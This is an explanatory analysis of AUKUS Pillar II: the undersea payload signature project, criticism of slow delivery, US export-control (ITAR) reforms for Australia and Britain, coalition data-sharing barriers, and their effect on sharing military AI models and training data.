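Britain accepted Sir Stephen Lovegrove's advice to narrow Pillar II to a few "signature" projects. On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced the first, payloads for undersea drones. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Pillar II Signature Project* divides the work into payloads, such as sensors and weapons, and enabling systems, which let a vehicle share information and work with others. The partners also plan shared standards and common control systems, which would build on what they tried at Autonomous Warrior.

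The partners have promised to start deliveries in 2027. The UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* says the first capabilities are expected to be in service by then. It gives no figure for Britain's contribution to the project, which Mondaq's *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* puts at £150 million.

A year or so is very little time to develop a new underwater weapon or sensor. In his June briefing for the Australian Department of Defence, David Nockels said Australia would manage this by concentrating on payloads it was already considering for its own forces and buying them from companies it already worked with. The partners were still settling the list of payloads at the time. Relying on existing plans and suppliers makes the 2027 date more believable, but it also means Australia might have bought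 some of the first payloads without AUKUS. Pillar II would add the ability to fit them to British and American vehicles.

There has been some progress since. On 13 September the British and American navies launched an exercise torpedo from Excalibur, a large British undersea vehicle, at a test range in Scotland. *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026) links the launch to the payload project. The torpedo was an inert Mk 48, which the United States and Australia developed together, so the test involved equipment from all three partners. The test was meant to prove that the torpedo and the vehicle could connect.

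Work on the enabling systems was also under way. Singsit (2026), in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, reported a new joint trial of crewed and autonomous systems in October. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) describes the technology brought by two British companies that had won AUKUS funding. SEA showed a tool that predicts how well underwater communications will work in given conditions. DAS showed software that lets undersea vehicles divide tasks among themselves with less direction from a central command, which is useful because water blocks most radio signals.

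The American fact sheet on the project does not mention AI, but software like DAS's will make some of the payloads more useful. It also raises a certification problem that a torpedo fitting does not. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* warns that engineers may update AI components faster than anyone can validate them, and that the three countries certify autonomous systems differently. A British payload could pass its tests in March, receive a new model in April and then need new approval in Australia. Retraining in the field, which officials presented as a strength at Upavon and Salisbury Plain, makes validation harder. Export rules may also limit which items can move freely.

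### Has Pillar II delivered?

Critics of Pillar II say that it has produced too little. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* blames a vague and very large agenda with little money of its own, and suggests that the partners should have started with problems to solve rather than with technologies. In Britain, the UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs* reported a warning that companies were "spending money on assumptions" because nobody had told them what AUKUS wanted. Luke Pollard, a defence minister with responsibility for Pillar II, accepted the criticism in principle, while senior officials pointed to the trials.

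On 28 April 2026, the House of Commons Defence Committee found the strategic case for AUKUS still sound, but listed "stalled Pillar 2 progress" among the threats to delivery, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026). A month later, as he helped announce the payload project, the British defence secretary John Healey said of AUKUS that "we talked too much and delivered too little". Squire Patton Boggs also quotes him as saying that this had changed under the three current governments. Healey had a political reason to contrast his government with the past, but this was still an unusual remark for a minister to make about a programme he runs.

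In his June briefing, Nockels said the claim that Pillar II had made no progress in five years "could not be further from the truth". The difficulty, he said, was that much of the work was classified. The work he could discuss from the previous year included the P-8A trial, the mock landing and a large exercise off Australia's east coast in late 2025, in which the partners tested about 30 products from industry.

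His reply is a reasonable explanation for the missing numbers, since no navy would publish the rate at which its aircraft detect submarines. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of equipment in service, because governments often announce that a ship or aircraft has entered service without revealing how well it performs. Nearly everything on Nockels's public list is a test, demonstration or exercise. The main exception is the undersea drones that he said the partners had sent on surveillance missions to protect seabed infrastructure, but the department's list of achievements places very similar missions within the Talisman Sabre exercise. Classified systems may already be in use, but people outside government cannot count them for or against the programme.

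Some of the disagreement is about what should count as delivery. The United States Studies Centre's *Patience please AUKUS Pillar 2 is indeed making progress* argues that regulatory changes are legitimate results, particularly early on, because without them every new project would run into the same barriers. By this standard, Pillar II has done a fair amount. But it was also supposed to produce results well before the submarines, and the centre's later *Impact and effort* (2026) recommends expanding the trials into a joint programme to field autonomous systems in large numbers, starting with swarms.

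In the December 2026 ASPI paper, Bryce Barros proposes a stricter standard. The partners should start from a shared military problem, check whether existing equipment or a change of tactics could solve it, and experiment only on what remains. They should then judge the result by its performance against requirements agreed beforehand and by the time from the agreed need to the first equipment in service. Counting demonstrations would not be enough. The payload project has a date, so outsiders can check it against part of this standard in 2027, but they can judge its performance only if the governments also publish some of the requirements.

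## What obstacles do officials name?

Officials most often name American export controls, which govern what technology may leave the United States, and security rules on who may see a country's secret data. A transfer can comply with one set of rules and still break the other. Signal has covered data sharing much more than export law, so the details of the law here come from government documents and outside analysts.

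### How ITAR reaches software, data and people

The U.S. State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (ITAR, 2024) cover everything on the US Munitions List, the department's catalogue of military equipment, software and know-how. A company normally needs the department's permission to send any of it abroad. The regulations also cover technical data, such as design drawings, so emailing a military drone's design to an engineer in Adelaide is an export, just as shipping the drone would be.

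Some of the listed software is close to military AI. According to KPMG's *U.S. State Department extends temporary modification of USML Category XI(b)* (2026), in August 2026 the State Department extended a control on certain intelligence systems and software, including items that "analyze and produce information from" the electromagnetic spectrum. That wording could well cover a model that identifies enemy radars from recorded signals.

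The U.S. International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover advice as well as hardware and data. In *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), which finalized the AUKUS exemption, the U.S. State Department answered a question about an American company that advises Australia's defence department on an intelligence system. The company would use classified information supplied by Australia and export no American hardware or data. The State Department replied that a classified service of this kind could still need approval, because it wants a say in how American expertise is used. It added that handling classified information does not by itself make a service classified.

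An Australian company that lawfully holds American data may need further authority to show it to an employee who is also a citizen of another country. Since 2024, approved British and Australian organizations have been able to share classified items with employees with dual nationality who hold a security clearance equivalent to US Secret or higher.

US controls also apply after export. An Australian company that builds something from US technical data may need American permission to pass the result on. In *AUKUS enablers*, a 2024 report for the United States Studies Centre, Greenwalt and Corben call this ITAR's "taint" and say it has discouraged allies and commercial companies from developing technology with the Pentagon.

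### The reforms of 2024

The Commerce Department, which controls dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and some less sensitive military items, moved first. In April 2024 it removed most of its licence requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom. In a slide presentation, *Export Control Changes for the AUKUS Partnership*, Johnson, Heidema and other officials from the three countries linked the change to more than 1,800 licences worth over $7.5 billion. They estimated that exporters would save an average of three weeks of processing time. Exporters still needed a licence for firearms and for horses sent by sea.

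That September the department added worldwide controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors, which also apply to the two allies. An exception may be available when the ally has its own controls on the same items.

The State Department's AUKUS exemption took effect on 1 September 2024, under a law that Congress had passed the previous December. It applies only to eligible items transferred to or within the three countries. American companies must be registered with the State Department, while British and Australian companies must apply through their own governments to become approved users. More than 700 British and Australian entities had become approved users by December 2025. Government departments qualify without joining the list of approved users. The exemption does not cover very large deals that require certification to Congress.

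The item must also not be on the Excluded Technologies List, which the department shortened between the first draft and the version that took effect. The department removed the exclusions for source code and for know-how about manufacturing classified uncrewed vessels, and it allowed some flight control systems for drones. But it added restrictions on design and engineering know-how for classified payloads and for making undersea drones harder to detect.

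Britain and Australia created their own exemptions to match. Their companies still have to follow those rules as well as the American ones.

### One engineer, before and after

Suppose an engineer in Adelaide wants to run an Australian target-detection model on an American military drone. She needs a description of how the drone's camera sends images to its computer, and the American manufacturer holds that description as controlled technical data.

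Before September 2024, the manufacturer would typically have applied for a licence or asked the State Department to approve a technical assistance agreement. The agreement would name the parties and what they could share. If the engineer later needed help from a software company in Melbourne, the manufacturer might have had to amend the agreement before she could show that company the data.

Now the manufacturer can check that her employer is an approved user, that the data is going to Australia and that the excluded list does not cover it. It can then send the file at once, without prior State Department review, and keep a record. The Melbourne company can also receive the file if it is an approved user.

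But if the data concerns a classified payload on the excluded list, the manufacturer still needs a licence or another exemption. The law sets a target of 30 days for deciding applications tied to agreements between governments and 45 days for others. The engineer would need separate authority to take the data to a trial in the Philippines. In December 2025 the department added an exemption for contractors who support the three countries' forces on deployment, but it covers only items that originally left the United States under a licence or other approval.

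Some transfers have become faster. Johnson and colleagues report that Britain's defence ministry passed ITAR-controlled data to a large contractor within a couple of days of the contractor's approval. The exemption also let Australian personnel use American equipment while training in Britain without the need to amend tens of agreements. The presentation promotes the reform, so successes are to be expected in it, but these examples involve the kinds of delay the exemption was meant to remove.

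### What the 70–80% estimate counts

Greenwalt and Corben estimated that the reforms would remove licence requirements for 70–80% of defence trade among the three countries. They give a breakdown only for trade between Australia and the United States, at about 70% by volume and 80% by value. The officials' presentation also gives 80%, for the value of existing commercial trade between the United States and each of its two partners.

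These figures estimate how much trade could use the exemption, whether or not it has done so. They are also based on existing trade, much of which may have little to do with Pillar II. A new undersea sensor could fall entirely within the remaining 20%. The officials' figure excludes sales between governments, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the United States may allow some sensitive AUKUS technology to move only through such sales.

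The State Department later checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and found that the excluded list would block about 18% of them from using the exemption. That figure is a share of applications and the 80% estimate is a share of dollar value, so the first doesn't confirm the second. The department processed the blocked requests in 16.6 days on average, which is quick for an arms licence.

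### Habits, exclusions and American control

Before the reform, Tanya Monro, Australia's chief defence scientist, called the legal changes potentially "the biggest shift" for AUKUS but warned that the culture of the three bureaucracies had to change too, according to Defense Daily's *ITAR Reform Requires Both Legal And Culture Changes For AUKUS Cooperation*.

Later events support her. On 18 February 2026, senior Australian and American officials exchanged letters encouraging the use of exemptions. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026), a fact sheet written jointly with the US Department of War, says companies should use them "rather than defaulting to licence applications". GWEO is Australia's programme for making guided weapons. The letters did not change the law, so officials evidently thought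 people were underusing the existing exemptions. The fact sheet does not say how often exemptions went unused or whether companies or officials were more at fault.

Companies have also complained about the excluded list. One told the State Department that the entry on technical data for submersible vessels would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS. The department kept the entry, saying it needed to protect critical technologies. Others wanted the exclusion based on the Missile Technology Control Regime to cover only complete drones. The regime is an international arrangement to limit the spread of missiles and large drones. The department refused because it did not want companies to interpret the regime for themselves, but it promised to review the list every year for five years.

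The lists can also differ between countries. Australian officials said in the presentation that theirs mirrored the other two, but the State Department wrote in December 2025 that the three would never align perfectly because the underlying laws differ. A company that checks only one list may therefore miss differences in the others.

Greenwalt and Corben argue more broadly that the reform spread the American system of control instead of creating a shared one. To get the exemption, Australia had to make its laws more like ITAR, even though it had argued that its existing controls were comparable. The State Department decided whether the changes were sufficient. Greenwalt and Corben describe the result as a free-trade zone that is "AUKUS by country, but not by technology".

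This criticism is fair, particularly since products made from exempted American data remain subject to ITAR. But Australia and Britain gained access in return, and Greenwalt and Corben themselves call the reform a significant step. An Australian company that sells mostly spare parts to American customers may benefit greatly, while a start-up that hoped to avoid ITAR may be worse off.

The exemption does not cover the rest of the Five Eyes. Canada has an older exemption for certain unclassified items, and the State Department rejected a request to bring it into the AUKUS arrangement. It also rejected a proposed general licence that would have let AUKUS members pass unclassified items to other Five Eyes and NATO countries.

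### The export rules in late 2026

The three defence ministers promised on 30 May 2026 to take "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow the excluded list, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026). They announced an undersea payload project the same day. Squire Patton Boggs pointed out two days later that the list still covered classified payloads for undersea drones, so it could apply to some of the technology the ministers wanted to share. The promise was political, and the list had not yet been amended.

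In November the State Department announced a wider set of ITAR reforms. IANS's *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners* (2026) reports that the department wants to decide licence applications within 50 days instead of 60, where practicable. The department also plans a general licence that would approve certain transfers to trusted governments in advance, but it had not named the governments or the equipment. A separate proposal to move some items from ITAR to Commerce Department control was open for comment until 30 November.

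The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026) still described the effort to exempt less sensitive items as a plan on 3 December. A general licence may do little for AUKUS, because much of what it covers could already qualify for the existing exemption. The payload project depends more on the list of items excluded from that exemption. IANS does not mention this list in its account of the November package.

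### Policy and trust in Signal's reports

For years, speakers at AFCEA's conferences have blamed policy for poor data sharing. AFCEA gave almost the same headline to an early Signal report from an army conference, *Policy Remains Major Barrier to Interoperability*, and to *Policy Remains Biggest Hurdle for Interoperability* (2021). Between the two, AFCEA's *It's Not Always a Technical Issue That Inhibits Coalition Interoperability* (2019) described a panel from four Five Eyes countries that said trust was central to the problem.

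The 2021 panel discussed the mission partner environment, a network on which US forces share information with allies. *Conducting Operations in a Mission Partner Environment* (Westphal and Lang, 2014) had presented the idea as a remedy for US forces' reliance on SIPRNET, their own secret network, which made it harder to work with allies. When the moderator asked what stood in the way of such an environment, the main answer was policy.

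"Policy" covers several problems, including classification. American staff often write a document or build a network for Americans only, then try to adapt it for allies. Brigadier General Jeth Rey of US Central Command wanted them to begin at "the releasable level" instead. A report written that way would leave out the secret source from the start, so nobody would have to remove it during a crisis.

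Another obstacle is getting approval to connect. Colonel James Turinetti said that permission to share encrypted information could take a year or two, although the equipment was ready. Brigadier General Jacqueline Brown of Indo-Pacific Command said that checking a partner's own system before it joined an American network could take up to 18 months. Commodore Carnie gave the same figure in 2026 when he complained about a sharing agreement. The two remarks suggest that long waits remain common, but they do not prove that nothing has improved, because Carnie may have meant a different process.

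Partners have their own restrictions. Japan might share a ship's position with Australia and the United States but not with every other country on the network. In GovCIO's *Indo-Pacific Leaders Say Coalition Comms ‘Not a Technical Problem’*, General Ray Phariss said that networks "can only mirror" the agreements between countries. Engineers cannot write access rules until governments decide what those rules should be.

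### Is the problem technical?

Colonel Alton Johnson, who ran communications for US Army Pacific, blamed law and policy more than funding or technology for barriers to data sharing. "It's not a technical problem," he told TechNet Indo-Pacific in October 2024. In AFCEA's *U.S. Army Uses New Path To Bypass Data Sharing Barriers*, he describes trying to add a third country to a two-country exercise. The data had the wrong classification for that country, and 30 to 40 organizations had to review it before the Army could change that.

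Johnson's team avoided the delay by using identity, credential and access management (ICAM), which checks who a user is and shows only the data that person may see. The three countries made an agreement and put the information in a shared environment. The United States still controlled what went into it, and the newcomer could read what it needed without entering the American network.

The example supports Johnson's claim, since the technology worked once people agreed on the rules. But he also said repeating the process for every partner would make the work grow "exponentially". If staff had to prepare a separate version for every possible group of partners, four partners would require 15 versions and five would require 31. At that scale, a good identity system with accurate labels on each piece of data becomes technically necessary.

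Differences in data standards can prevent allies from using each other's data even when their governments agree to share it. Suppose an Australian aircraft and an American ship both detect an unfamiliar radar. The aircraft records the timing of each pulse, while the ship saves only the name of the closest match in its library. Even if both governments approved the exchange immediately, an engineer could not train one model on the two recordings, because the ship did not save the pulse timing. Brigadier Lister noted in 2022 that the Indo-Pacific has nothing like NATO's standardization agreements. Phariss also warned that some countries' cybersecurity is weaker than others', which gives a security officer a technical reason to refuse a connection.

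Johnson is probably right about connecting networks, the subject of his panel, but his claim does not hold for everything allies need to do with the data afterwards.

### Networks the allies are building

The Five Eyes countries have tried to work on common systems earlier in the process. In October 2024 they made an arrangement on Project Overmatch, the US Navy's programme to link its ships, aircraft and sensors. They held a digital summit in November 2025, six months before their defence information chiefs met at the Pentagon. This approach is close to what Lenderman meant by "integrated by design", though each country would still have to decide which secrets to put into a common system.

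American commands have built several partner networks. In AFCEA's *U.S. Army’s Indo-Pacific Tactical MPE Ready To Fight Tonight*, an officer from the Army's I Corps called its version ready for combat. But Jason Martin of the Defense Information Systems Agency said in AFCEA's *A New Vision for Mission Partner Networking* that changes in the wider effort had not gone far enough. Yuri Camesi, a technical adviser at I Corps, told the 2024 panel that his biggest frustration was services running similar projects without knowing it.

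A network for the whole region had its first test at the Balikatan exercise in the Philippines in spring 2026. Naval News' *New INDOPACOM Mission Network links allies during Balikatan* (2026) reports that it connected American, Philippine, Australian, Japanese, New Zealand and Canadian forces. The network is "zero-trust", so it checks each user's access instead of trusting everyone who has already connected. A later headline on AFCEA's website, from TechNet Indo-Pacific 2026, reports that US Army Pacific and its allies have deployed the "long-awaited" PACOM Mission Network, apparently the same one.

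Johnson had asked for a network that stayed in place between exercises so that people could train on it. Whether this network remains in place matters more than how well it worked for two weeks.

### What this means for AI models and training data

For AI, classification is probably a bigger obstacle than the export rules on code. The State Department dropped its blanket exclusion for source code in 2024, so approved users can often exchange a model's software without a licence. The data is harder to release because a recording of a submarine, for example, also reveals how well the sensor detects sound. A navy may refuse to share such recordings even with an ally that has permission to buy the sensor.

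Sharing the trained model instead of the recordings may not solve this. Engineers can sometimes recover information about training data from a model, so a security officer may want to classify the model at the same level as the recordings. If the model also contains controlled American technical data, Australia may need US permission to pass it to Canada or New Zealand.

Frequent updates make the delays worse. The RAAIT team retrained a model in under ten hours, while the State Department took an average of 16.6 days, about forty times as long, to process requests that the excluded list had blocked. A broad advance approval could cover later versions of a model, but only if the new training data stayed within its terms. Otherwise, most of the time needed to update a model would be spent waiting for permission.

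Rules written specifically for AI are less of a concern. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of advanced chips and some powerful models, but the US government never enforced it. The Commerce Department's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) formally withdrew it in November 2026.

Johnson hoped that AI could also speed up data sharing by helping staff choose the right classification and send each file to the right partners. This could save a great deal of work, but wrongly releasing a file can do more harm than wrongly withholding one. An officer can ask again for a withheld file, but a disclosure cannot be undone, and the country that owned the secret may stop contributing data.
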